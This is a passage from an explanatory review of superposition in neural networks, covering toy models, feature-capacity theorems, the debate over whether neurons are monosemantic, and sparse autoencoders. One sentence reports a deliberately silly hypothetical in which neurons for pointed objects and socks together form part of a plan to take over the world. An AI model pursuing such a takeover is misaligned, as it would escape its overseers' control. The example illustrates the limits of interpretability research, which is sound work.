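$$p < \frac{\min(1, I)}{1 + I}$$

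If the two features are equally important, sharing is best whenever each is present in less than half of inputs. If one is ten times as important as the other, the threshold falls to about 9%. The best arrangement changes abruptly at the threshold, which Elhage and colleagues call a phase change. They found similar boundaries in trained networks.

These boundaries depend on the details of the model. Shi and colleagues describe a theorem by Scherlis and others (2022) for a different toy model, which has a quadratic objective and features that average zero. In that model, a feature $f$ of intermediate importance shares dimensions with others only if $\mathbb{E}[f^4]/\mathbb{E}[f^2]^2$ is above 3, the value for a normal distribution. If a feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability on a fraction $p$ of inputs and zero on the rest, this ratio is $1/p$, so the feature must be nonzero on fewer than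 a third of inputs to share dimensions.

The directions also form regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and measured how much of a dimension each feature had to itself:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert w_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

Here $\hat w_i$ is $w_i$ scaled to length 1. A feature at right angles to all the others has $D_i = 1$. The measured values clustered at a few fractions, which correspond to particular arrangements:

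| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | $D_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Several of these are also solutions to the Thomson problem in chemistry, the problem of how electrons that repel one another spread out on a sphere. In the triangle, the three directions are 120° apart, so a feature that is active alone contributes −1/2 of its value to each of the other two readings, and the ReLU removes both errors. But the three directions add up to zero, so an input with all three features equally active has the same activations as an empty input, and no decoder can tell them apart.

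Elhage and colleagues warned that the shapes seemed "too elegant to be true" and might partly be a peculiarity of their model. The shapes are also fragile. When the researchers made one feature of a pentagon rare enough, the network dropped it and the other four collapsed into two pairs of opposites.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the same kind of network with 10,000 equally important features, of which an average of 50 were active at once. Narrow networks stored more features than they had dimensions but failed to store some, even though all the features were alike. Networks above a critical width stored every feature. This width grows roughly as $\bar E \log(d/\bar E)$, where $\bar E$ is the average number of active features. The researchers derived this approximation by treating interference as random noise. It matched their trained networks,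 but they did not prove it for every network.

### How many features can a layer store?

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved how well the best joint choice of directions and decoder can do, though training may not find that choice. They distinguish the claim that a network represents features linearly, as in $h = Wf$, from the claim that a linear decoder can read them back, which researchers often treat as the same claim.

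Suppose at most $k$ of the $d$ features are active at once, with values between −1 and 1. Garg and colleagues proved that a linear decoder can estimate every feature's value to within $\varepsilon$ if the width $m$ is on the order of $k^2 \log d / \varepsilon^2$. Their proof uses random directions, which overlap very little in a high-dimensional space. If every overlap is below $\varepsilon/k$, then $k$ active features together cause an error below $\varepsilon$.

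They also proved that no design can avoid nearly quadratic growth in $k$, as long as $d$ is large enough. If the layer is too narrow, the estimate of some feature must respond to at least $2k$ other features by more than $\varepsilon/k$ each. At least $k$ of those responses have the same sign, so an input that activates exactly $k$ of the features with same-sign responses pushes the estimate off by more than $\varepsilon$.

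Sparse optimization needs much less width. This decoder looks for the feature values that reproduce $h$ exactly and have the smallest total size:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f'} \sum_i |f'_i| \quad \text{subject to} \quad Wf' = h$$

Classical results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, show that a nonlinear decoder can exactly recover any $k$ active features out of $d$ at a width of about $k \log(d/k)$, if the feature directions are suitable, as random ones usually are. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly doubles the width this decoder needs, but almost quadruples the width a linear decoder needs.

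Both decoders can handle far more features than dimensions when few are active, because the width grows only with the logarithm of $d$. The linear limit matters because each neuron in the next layer starts from a linear readout. Garg and colleagues proved that adding a bias and a ReLU doesn't avoid the near-quadratic growth if the decoder has to determine whether each feature is present. This is compatible with the case of two features in one dimension, where the sign of $h$ already identifies the active feature when only one is present, and the ReLU improves only the estimate of its value.

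The quadratic bound covers every possible combination, including the worst one. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, asks for less. If the directions are random and the $k$ active features are fixed without regard to them, a linear decoder succeeds with probability at least $1 - \delta$ when, ignoring noise,

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2} \ln\frac{2d}{\delta}$$

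For 100,000 features with 20 active, an error of at most 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, this gives about 2,700 dimensions. The formula in Garg and colleagues' proof gives about 88,000 for the same numbers, which is not much less than one dimension per feature. The proofs guarantee that these widths are enough, but smaller ones may also work.

Vompa's assumption seems closer to ordinary use, since a network doesn't have to handle every combination of 20 features. But the directions come from training and the combinations come from the data, so neither is random and they may depend on each other. For example, "Christmas" and "December" can point in similar directions, which strengthens both when they occur together but makes "Christmas in July" harder to read.

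None of these theorems shows that a language model's activations have the form $h = Wf$. Klindt and colleagues derive this form from assumptions, chiefly that hidden variables generate each input and that the network's activations preserve those variables. They acknowledge that the first assumption is somewhat controversial.

The theorems also assume that we know the directions. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives conditions under which the directions are essentially unique: the directions must be well behaved, and the data must cover enough combinations of features. A rival dictionary with fewer entries may still describe every activation, but for some inputs it must use at least twice as many entries. The result does not establish whether sparse autoencoders find the unique directions in practice.

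### Computing with shared neurons

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) distinguish representational from computational superposition. Representational superposition only requires the network to recover stored features later. In computational superposition, a layer computes with more features than it has neurons, which is harder to achieve because nonlinear functions add further interference.

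Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that computation can need far more width than storage. One of their tasks is to take $d$ features that are either present or absent and output them in a different order. There are $d!$ possible orders, so specifying one takes about $d \log_2 d$ bits. A network with a fixed number of layers of width $m$ has on the order of $m^2$ weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the network can be set to perform any of the reorderings only if

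$$m^2 \gtrsim d \log d$$

For a million features, Adler and Shavit's limit on width, $\sqrt{d \log_2 d}$, is about 4,500. Storing the same features, with a fixed number active at once, needs a width that grows only with $\log_2 d$, or about 20. Both figures leave out constant factors. Adler and Shavit also designed a network for inputs with at most two active features, and its width of about $\sqrt{d}\log d$ comes close to their limit.

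The limit applies to a design that must be able to perform any task in a large family, and a single task may need much less. Shi and colleagues report a construction by Hänni and others (2024) for one fixed task, computing the logical AND of every pair of features. Each neuron is connected to a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it becomes active when at least two of them are present. To read "A and B", we average all the neurons connected to both. Some of these neurons also respond when A and C are present, but these extra responses mostly average out if few features are active at once.

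This computes about $d^2/2$ functions when the input features are themselves in superposition, using a number of neurons that grows roughly as $\sqrt{d}$. The proof holds for very large $d$ and a fixed number of active features, and it can be useless at realistic sizes. In the version where every input feature has its own dimension, the number of neurons grows as $\log^8 d$, and that factor alone is about 25 billion for a million features.

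Hänni and others also found that a suitable random network already makes all these ANDs readable. So if a probe can read "A and B" from a layer, that is poor evidence that training built a circuit to compute it.

### Is "compressed computation" an example?

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but training may never find them. Elhage and colleagues had trained a small network that shared neurons to compute absolute values. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. Its error was lower than that of a network that computes 50 ReLUs perfectly and ignores the other 50, so it seemed to be computing more than 50 of them. They called this "compressed computation" and suspected that it might be subtly different from computation in superposition.

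Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the architecture. The network first turned its inputs into random directions in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. These directions were not quite at right angles, so the stream carried a little of each input into the outputs for the others. The neurons could reduce the error by correcting for this leakage. Bhagat and colleagues showed that the neurons were effectively learning

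$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx$$

where the matrix $M$ describes the leakage. When they set $M$ to zero, the advantage over the simple strategy disappeared. A network first trained with the leakage also lost its advantage when they continued training without it. This is strong evidence that the network was exploiting $M$. The explanation is incomplete, though, because weights that they designed from $M$ alone beat the simple strategy but did not match the trained network.

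Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then removed the leakage. When they trained the network to minimize squared error, it still computed half of the functions and ignored the rest. When they trained it to minimize the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 about equally well.

Suppose a network can either ignore half of the features, with an error of 1 on each of those and 0 on the others, or represent all of them with an error of 0.75 each. The average squared error is 0.5 for the first option and 0.56 for the second, so squared error favours ignoring half the features. The average fourth power of the error is 0.5 for the first and 0.32 for the second, so it favours representing all of them.

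In the trained network, each feature used five to seven of the 50 neurons, and 10 to 12 features shared each neuron. To test this account, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activations that one feature produced and placed them on another feature's neurons. For every pair they tried, the network's largest output switched to the second feature. The network's loss was about 26 times lower than the loss of the best strategy they tested in which features didn't share neurons. However, its outputs were systematically too small, which limits interference but makes them less accurate.

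Stefan Heimersheim is an author of all three papers, so the later work is more a correction and a second attempt than a dispute between rival groups. The original network probably isn't an example of computation in superposition, but the new one probably is. The results are compatible because the two networks had different training objectives. Every loss exponent above 2 that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried produced sharing, but language models are normally trained on cross-entropy, so the result doesn't establish that language models learn to compute this way.

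### A possible explanation of scaling laws

A language model's error falls fairly predictably as the model grows, a pattern called a neural scaling law. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu et al., 2025) proposes that superposition explains the part of this law that depends on the model's width. The paper uses a toy model similar to that of Elhage and colleagues and distinguishes two regimes.

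Under weak superposition, the network represents only some features, and most of its error comes from the ones it leaves out. How quickly the error falls with width then depends on how common those features are. Suppose the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above 1, and the network keeps the $m$ most common ones. The total frequency of the rest is roughly proportional to

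$$\int_m^\infty i^{-\alpha}\, di = \frac{m^{-(\alpha - 1)}}{\alpha - 1}$$

If $\alpha$ is 1.5, doubling the width reduces this error by only about 30%.

Under strong superposition, the network represents every feature and the error comes from interference. The squared overlap between two random directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions averages $1/m$. If the error is proportional to this overlap, doubling the width $m$ halves the error, and the exact frequencies of the features hardly matter. Liu and colleagues' simulations matched this prediction over a wide range of frequencies, but the error fell faster than $1/m$ when the frequencies fell steeply enough.

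The $1/m$ law therefore depends on the directions being spread out almost evenly and on the network representing all the features. Guo and colleagues found the same law in their networks, but only above the critical width. Below it, the error depended only weakly on width.

Liu and colleagues also compared their prediction with openly available language models, treating each token as a feature. They estimated that the error falls as width to the power −0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted −1. The measured token frequencies are also in the range where the toy model predicts such a law. This is encouraging, but other mechanisms could produce a similar exponent. The evidence about overlaps comes from the model's last step, which converts activations into scores for tokens, and it doesn't show that interference causes the errors in earlier layers. A better test would change the width or the feature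 frequencies and check whether the measured interference predicts how much the error changes.

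## Do trained language models use superposition?

Trained language models probably do use superposition, but the best-known evidence is weaker than researchers used to think. For years, the main sign of superposition was that so many neurons are polysemantic, but superposition is only one possible explanation for that. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* says that many researchers and grantmakers conflate the two. It quotes a glossary in which Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, writes that superposition among neurons implies polysemanticity but not the other way round.

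### Features spread over several neurons

The most direct early evidence from language models came from Gurnee and colleagues in 2023. They trained probes that could use only a few of a layer's neurons, and looked for more than 100 features in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A feature probably has its own neuron if a probe limited to one neuron does as well as a probe with many. If accuracy keeps rising as the probe gets more neurons, the feature is spread across several of them.

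They found neurons in the middle layers that seemed dedicated to one kind of context, such as French text. In the early layers, the neurons that responded to "social security" also responded to many unrelated phrases. No single neuron identified the phrase, but several together did. For example, if three neurons each responded to a different random 5% of all word pairs, all three would respond to only about one pair in 8,000.

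Language has far more common word pairs than an early layer has neurons, so it makes sense for word pairs to share neurons there. But a hundred features would fit easily into a layer with thousands of neurons, so the probes didn't show that any layer holds more features than it has neurons. A probe would also need several neurons to detect a feature if each feature had its own dimension but that dimension didn't line up with a neuron.

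The same ambiguity affects some of the evidence from image models. InceptionV1 has neurons that detect curves at particular angles, with gaps between the angles. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find curve detectors that fill some of these gaps, and to split some polysemantic neurons into parts with fewer meanings. This is good evidence that some of the network's features don't line up with its neurons, but it doesn't establish that there are more features than dimensions.

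### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Features at right angles to one another don't need superposition, even if they are rotated away from the neurons, as with the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Rotation is less likely in an MLP layer than in the residual stream, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. A feature with its own neuron can be cut off at zero without affecting any other feature.

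Neurons can also become polysemantic by accident. Lecomte and others (2023) demonstrated this in small networks that had plenty of neurons. Before training, the random weights connect each feature slightly more strongly to some neurons than to others. If training also rewards sparse activations, the strongest connection grows and the others shrink, until one neuron represents the feature. Nothing stops two features from ending up on the same neuron. If each of $n$ features settles on one of $m$ neurons at random, the expected number of pairs that share a neuron is

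$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2m}$$

With 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, about 50 pairs of features share a neuron, even though more than 9,000 neurons represent nothing. The network would need about half a million neurons to reduce the expected number of such pairs to one. Researchers who found the shared neurons might conclude that the network had too few neurons, when it had ten times as many as it needed.

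The third possibility is that the neuron responds to one thing and researchers have misdescribed it. Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, now thinks this explains much of what the field called polysemanticity. thezvi quotes his example of a neuron in a frontier language model that responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali text and to web addresses written in Base64, which encodes data as letters and digits. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the addresses and found words containing "pr".

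### The cat-and-car neuron

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, presented what he calls a working hypothesis in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that networks follow one learning principle, grouping similar things together, and that the field was wrong to add a second, superposition, which groups unrelated things.

Cammarata's best-known example is InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron. He had seen its images hundreds of times before he noticed that a cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle are both V-shaped. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata says that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred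 similar neurons, each detecting a pose that cars, dogs and other objects can share.

The V shape is a plausible explanation of why cats and cars share a neuron, and it also fits pictures unrelated to either. But it is easy to find a description that fits a set of pictures after looking at them, especially a broad one. A better test would be to show the network V shapes that belong to no familiar object, along with cats and cars altered to look rounder. Cammarata has already qualified the claim in a revision of 30 October, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, saying that the neuron still detects cats and cars and that they have the V shape in common.

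Cammarata also reinterprets the car circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019, which gave superposition its name. He now says that no later neuron reads the combination of dog neurons from which they thought the car could be recovered. This is a serious problem for the original example, because storing a feature is useful only if a later part of the network can retrieve it. He never saw another circuit like it and knows of no published one.

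Retraining InceptionV1 gave evidence against superposition that is harder to dismiss as a matter of wording. Researchers who first studied the network could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata blames problems in the architecture that made the late layers learn badly. He trained a version with later architectural improvements, on the same data and at the same size, and judges 99% to 100% of its last-layer neurons easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks represented coarser concepts, rather than the combinations of unrelated things that superposition would predict. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car, where larger networks had separate neurons for specific cars.

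If this holds up, it is strong evidence that a lack of space was not what made InceptionV1's neurons messy. The implications for language models are less clear. InceptionV1 sorts photographs into about 1,000 categories and has roughly that many neurons in its last layer, so the full-sized network has little need for neuron sharing. The small versions are a better test, but even they only have to choose among those categories. A language model has to keep track of names, facts, grammar and much else, most of which is irrelevant to any given token. In toy models, sharing is useful under these conditions.

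### Recursive generalization

Neurons come to look polysemantic through a process Cammarata calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron branches out from its first job into related ones as it learns. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it an arbitrary mixture of a letter pair and a phrase, but its history shows that each step was small. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 in its original form, which still produces messy late layers, and followed the least legible neurons he could find. They too had branched out into what he considers reasonable, closely related jobs.

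This changes how he thinks a neuron should be described. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes him saying he used to think of neurons as nouns, such as a car or a curve, and now thinks of them "more as control flow". On this view, we should ask what a neuron lets through to the rest of the network and what it blocks. It matters much less whether people have a single word for the things it responds to.

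The difficulty is that a chain of small steps can connect almost any two things. "Diy" is close to "iy" in spelling and to "do it yourself" in meaning, but "iy" and "do it yourself" have little in common. Nanda's main objection is similar. IBTimes UK reports that he called the work interesting but thought the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He also said it was "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

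Cammarata and Nanda could agree about every input that activates the "iy" neuron and still disagree about whether it has one meaning. But the two explanations have different implications. Superposition implies that the things sharing a neuron are unrelated, so knowing one tells us almost nothing about the others. If recursive generalization is right, the first meaning should help us guess the rest.

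### From 1.7% to 90%

In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure. The essay estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a much newer model from Alibaba, roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and the remaining 2% to 4% are not yet understood. The figures for the two models measure different things, though they have often appeared side by side.

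A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. The neurons in GPT-2 XL barely go below zero, so in practice they have only one. In many newer models, including Qwen3, each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, a gate $g$ and a value $u$:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g) \cdot u$$

SiLU is a smooth version of the ReLU, so the neuron's activation is close to zero when $g$ is very negative. If $g$ is 3 and $u$ is 2, the activation is about 5.7. If $u$ is −2, it is about −5.7. The neuron adds the same vector to the residual stream in both cases, but with opposite signs. Positive and negative activations may occur on quite different inputs, so the audit examines them separately.

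Scoring each pole separately is a sensible way to study such neurons, but it makes them look cleaner. A neuron that is positive for cars and negative for dogs would count as clean because each pole has one job. Yet storing cars as +1 and dogs as −1 in a single number is the simplest example of superposition. The 90% figure is also a share of poles rather than neurons. If a neuron's two poles were independent, only 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole.

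The criterion changed as well. In the 2023 project, one language model wrote a description of each neuron, and another used the description to predict the neuron's activations. The score depended on how well the predictions matched the actual activations, so a neuron with an obvious meaning could fail because its description was poor. The new audits use much better AI tools to estimate whether a neuron or pole has one main function.

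| Audit | Model | Unit | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Neuron | A description predicts the activations well | 1.7% |
| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | Neuron | One main meaning | About 70% |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Pole | One main job | About 90% |

The middle row, which Hindustan Times reports, comes closest to a fair comparison because the model is the same. Its figure comes from a random sample of 500 neurons, so the sampling error is only about four percentage points. But the jump from 1.7% to 70% reflects both better tools and an easier question, and nobody has separated the two effects. thezvi, who thinks the essay is good work but some of the excitement about it was excessive, makes the same point about the jump to 90%.

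Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and says that the share depends on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation the audit includes. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. When he considered only strong activations, about 97% of neurons in the sets he examined more closely were not arbitrary mixtures, but these samples were small. He doubts that a single score matters much, but kept one partly because early reviewers felt lost without it.

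The treatment of weak activations could greatly affect the result. If a feature is in superposition across many neurons, each neuron may respond to it only weakly, so an audit of each neuron's strongest activations would miss it. Such an audit can correctly identify a neuron's main function and still leave out its other functions.

### The follow-up studies

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Weak activations therefore matter little on average, but the damage from removing them could still be concentrated in a few rare situations, which an average would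 hide.

They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these connections into "modes", or distinct roles. Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the others. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and a second model used it to tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating it. New text written from the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

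These tests are much better than asking whether a description sounds right, but they test whether a neuron is predictable, not whether it has one meaning. The paper describes a neuron that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. A short description such as "Colorado, and occasionally tornadoes" could predict its activations well, although the two topics have little to do with each other. Telling a neuron's preferred text from random text is also fairly easy, since most random text is unrelated to any particular neuron. Tigges and colleagues themselves say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, a more modest position than the title of Cammarata's essay suggests.

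In a pseudonymous reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) checked whether the result about weak activations holds in other models. The test allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token. In all four families of dense models (those without mixture-of-experts layers), the larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons, or about 14,000 per token, while the largest needed 21.5%, or about 286,000. The number needed grew far less in other families, by a factor of only 1.4 in Granite.

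Someone who wants to explain one prediction of the largest Gemma model may therefore have to account for hundreds of thousands of active neurons, even if each one is easy to describe. inneratom-ai also found that the experts' neurons can look more selective than they are, because the router has already sorted the tokens and each neuron receives only a limited range of them. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective as the router's sorting did. Nobody has run this check on Goodfire's model, where the router's choices depend much less on which token it is given.

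Neither result about weak activations distinguishes superposition from the alternatives. We would expect sparse activity if each neuron had one narrow function, but superposition also works best when few features are active at once.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the model's output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it raises the score for "John" (the tool is John the Ripper). In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

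This is probably the best argument that polysemanticity has been overstated, because it explains why one neuron would respond to such different inputs. It also fits Cammarata's advice to look at how a neuron affects the rest of the network. But the John neuron would still be hard to classify, because it has at least two meanings if they are defined by its inputs and only one if defined by its output.

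### Would clean neurons rule out superposition?

Even if every neuron in a language model had exactly one meaning, the residual stream would probably still have to be in superposition. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which all write to a stream with 1,600 dimensions. If 70% of them each had a different meaning, there would be about 215,000 meanings, or 134 per dimension, so the vectors these neurons add to the stream would have to overlap.

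But there may be far fewer separate features than jobs. A neuron for sports cars and a neuron for vans could each write a mixture of a few shared properties, such as "vehicle" and "fast". Later layers also erase some of what earlier layers write, so the residual stream doesn't have to hold everything at once. The argument makes superposition in the residual stream likely but doesn't prove it.

The token vectors are a simpler case. GPT-2 XL represents each of about 50,000 tokens as a vector of 1,600 numbers. If each token counts as a feature, the model represents more than 30 features per dimension before the first layer. This is easy to do because each position starts with only one token. But if tokens such as "Christmas" and "December" are combinations of a smaller set of properties, then those properties are the features to count, and there may be no more of them than dimensions.

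The residual stream has no preferred axes, so researchers would still have to look for the directions that represent features in it, even if every neuron represented a single feature. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, seems to accept this. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he describes MLPs as already fairly sparse and tractable, but expects researchers to use a different tool for the residual stream and another for attention.

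Other objections question how useful clean neurons would be. Nanda worries that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. In a deliberately silly example from Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be harmless alone but form part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Head Topics reports a related objection, that researchers must also explain how neurons combine into circuits to fully understand a network. Cammarata expects this to get easier as researchers label more of the network, since explaining one part limits what its neighbours can be doing. So far that is a hope, and he calls its most ambitious version highly speculative.

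### What would settle it?

In principle, researchers could count the features a decoder can recover from a layer and compare the total with the number of dimensions, but the total depends on what they count as a feature. A list of 100 features contains 4,950 pairs, and a probe may be able to read many of these as well. A fair count would include only features that the network uses and that are not just combinations of others on the list. Researchers have not agreed on how to make such a count for a language model.

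Researchers can test whether the things that share a neuron are related by measuring how often they occur together in ordinary text, which is easier than judging whether they are similar. Superposition should mostly combine features that rarely occur together, while recursive generalization should often combine things that do, such as Trump and MAGA hats. The test would have to cover many neurons because it wouldn't decide every individual case. For example, cat faces and car fronts seldom appear in the same photograph but do share a shape.

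Researchers could also repeat Cammarata's experiment on size with language models by training narrow and wide models on the same text. If he is right, neurons in the narrow models will have broader meanings. If those neurons instead respond to unrelated things that have separate neurons in the wide models, that would be good evidence for superposition.

inneratom-ai has announced a study that will label neurons to test the 90% figure. Such a study should include fake neurons, made by mixing the strongest examples from two real neurons chosen at random. If the judges find one main job for many of the fakes as well, the 90% figure is too high.

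## Do sparse autoencoders find the network's own features?

Sparse autoencoders have been the main tool for finding feature directions since 2023. They reliably produce directions that people can describe, but that doesn't show that the network uses them.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder converts an activation vector $x$ into a long list of numbers called latents, most of which are zero. The decoder assigns a direction to each latent and rebuilds $x$ as a weighted sum of those directions:

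$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the value of latent $i$, $e_i$ is the direction it reads from and $d_i$ is the direction it writes. The number of latents, $F$, is usually many times the number of dimensions. Training adjusts the directions and the constants $b_i$ and $c$ to minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i \rVert\Big]$$

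The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, whose weight $\lambda$ the researcher chooses, penalizes total activity and so pushes most latents to zero. Multiplying each latent by the length of $d_i$ ensures that training can't lower the penalty just by making the latents tiny and the directions very long. Neither term depends on what the network later does with $x$.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) first tried to avoid the need for a dictionary by training models with so few active neurons that superposition was impossible. The neurons were still polysemantic. The paper explains why using an example with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron responds to one feature, the average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it responds to two, the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$,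 so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

"Towards Monosemanticity" describes autoencoders trained on an ordinary one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. One of these neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 latents, and the team argued that a typical latent was interpretable. They didn't use sparse optimization, which can recover features from narrower layers, because they worried that it might find features the model itself can't access. They took no position on whether models are really made of features or features are just a convenient description.

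In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although the team had trained the autoencoder only on text. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The team said it lacked a rigorous way to check whether the features captured the model's computations.

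### Transcoders

An autoencoder describes the activations at one place in the network, so it doesn't explain how one layer's features produce the next layer's. Transcoders, which attribution graphs rely on, have the same design but learn to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input. If latent $i$ in one transcoder writes $d_i$ to the residual stream and an active latent $j$ in a later one reads along $e_j$, the direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ is

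$$f_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

For example, if $f_i$ is 3 and the dot product is 0.5, the contribution is 1.5. Only $f_i$ depends on the input, so researchers can compute the dot product once from the weights. They can't do this with an autoencoder, because the path between its latents runs through the MLP's nonlinear function.

But the connection is part of the transcoder, so it describes the network only as well as the transcoder imitates the layer. Shi and colleagues' survey of superposition reports conflicting evidence on how good the imitation is. Dunefsky and others (2024) found that transcoders matched or beat autoencoders in GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, while Google DeepMind's researchers found them strictly worse at six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Both groups acknowledge that differences in how carefully they tuned the methods may explain the results.

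### Splitting and absorption

Splitting, where a wider dictionary replaces one latent for cats with several for breeds, follows from the loss. Suppose the activations are (1, 0.3) for Siamese cats and (1, −0.3) for Persian cats. A single latent along (1, 0) leaves a squared error of 0.09 on every cat. With one latent for each breed, the error is zero and the activity on each cat rises only from 1 to 1.04. Because the loss penalizes activity but not extra latents, the split dictionary has the lower loss unless $\lambda$, the weight on the activity penalty, is large.

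The split could be a real discovery if the network distinguishes the breeds. But splitting can also happen when the data have no finer structure. Shi and colleagues describe an example by Makelov and others (2025) with data consisting of two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents has a lower loss than the best dictionary of two latents for almost every penalty tried.

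Absorption is harder to notice. It happens when one feature implies another, as "snake" implies "starts with S". Suppose the network represents these two features with directions $w_1$ (starts with S) and $w_2$ (snake), each of length 1 and at right angles. Its activation is then $w_1$ on "sun" and $w_1 + w_2$ on "snake". Two dictionaries reconstruct both words perfectly:

| | Separate latents | Absorbing latents |
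|---|---|---|
| Direction written by the "S" latent | $w_1$ | $w_1$ |
| Direction written by the "snake" latent | $w_2$ | $w_1 + w_2$ |
| Active on "sun" | "S" | "S" |
| Active on "snake" | "S" and "snake" | "snake" only |
| Penalty on "snake", divided by $\lambda$ | 2 | $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ |

The second dictionary has a lower training loss, so training favours an "S" latent that doesn't activate on "snake". The encoder can achieve this by taking the dot product with $w_1 - w_2$, which gives 1 on "sun" and 0 on "snake". If we looked only at the words that activate this latent, our description would seem perfect, because they would all start with S.

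Chanin and others (2025) derived this effect and also found it in Gemma 2 2B. A latent for words that begin with S did not activate on "short", but a latent for the word itself did. Removing the second latent lowered the model's score for the correct first letter by more than 6 logits relative to the other letters. When they took the "starts with S" part out of that latent's direction, removing the latent no longer had this effect on the score. This is strong evidence of absorption for one latent, but their wider tests covered only first letters.

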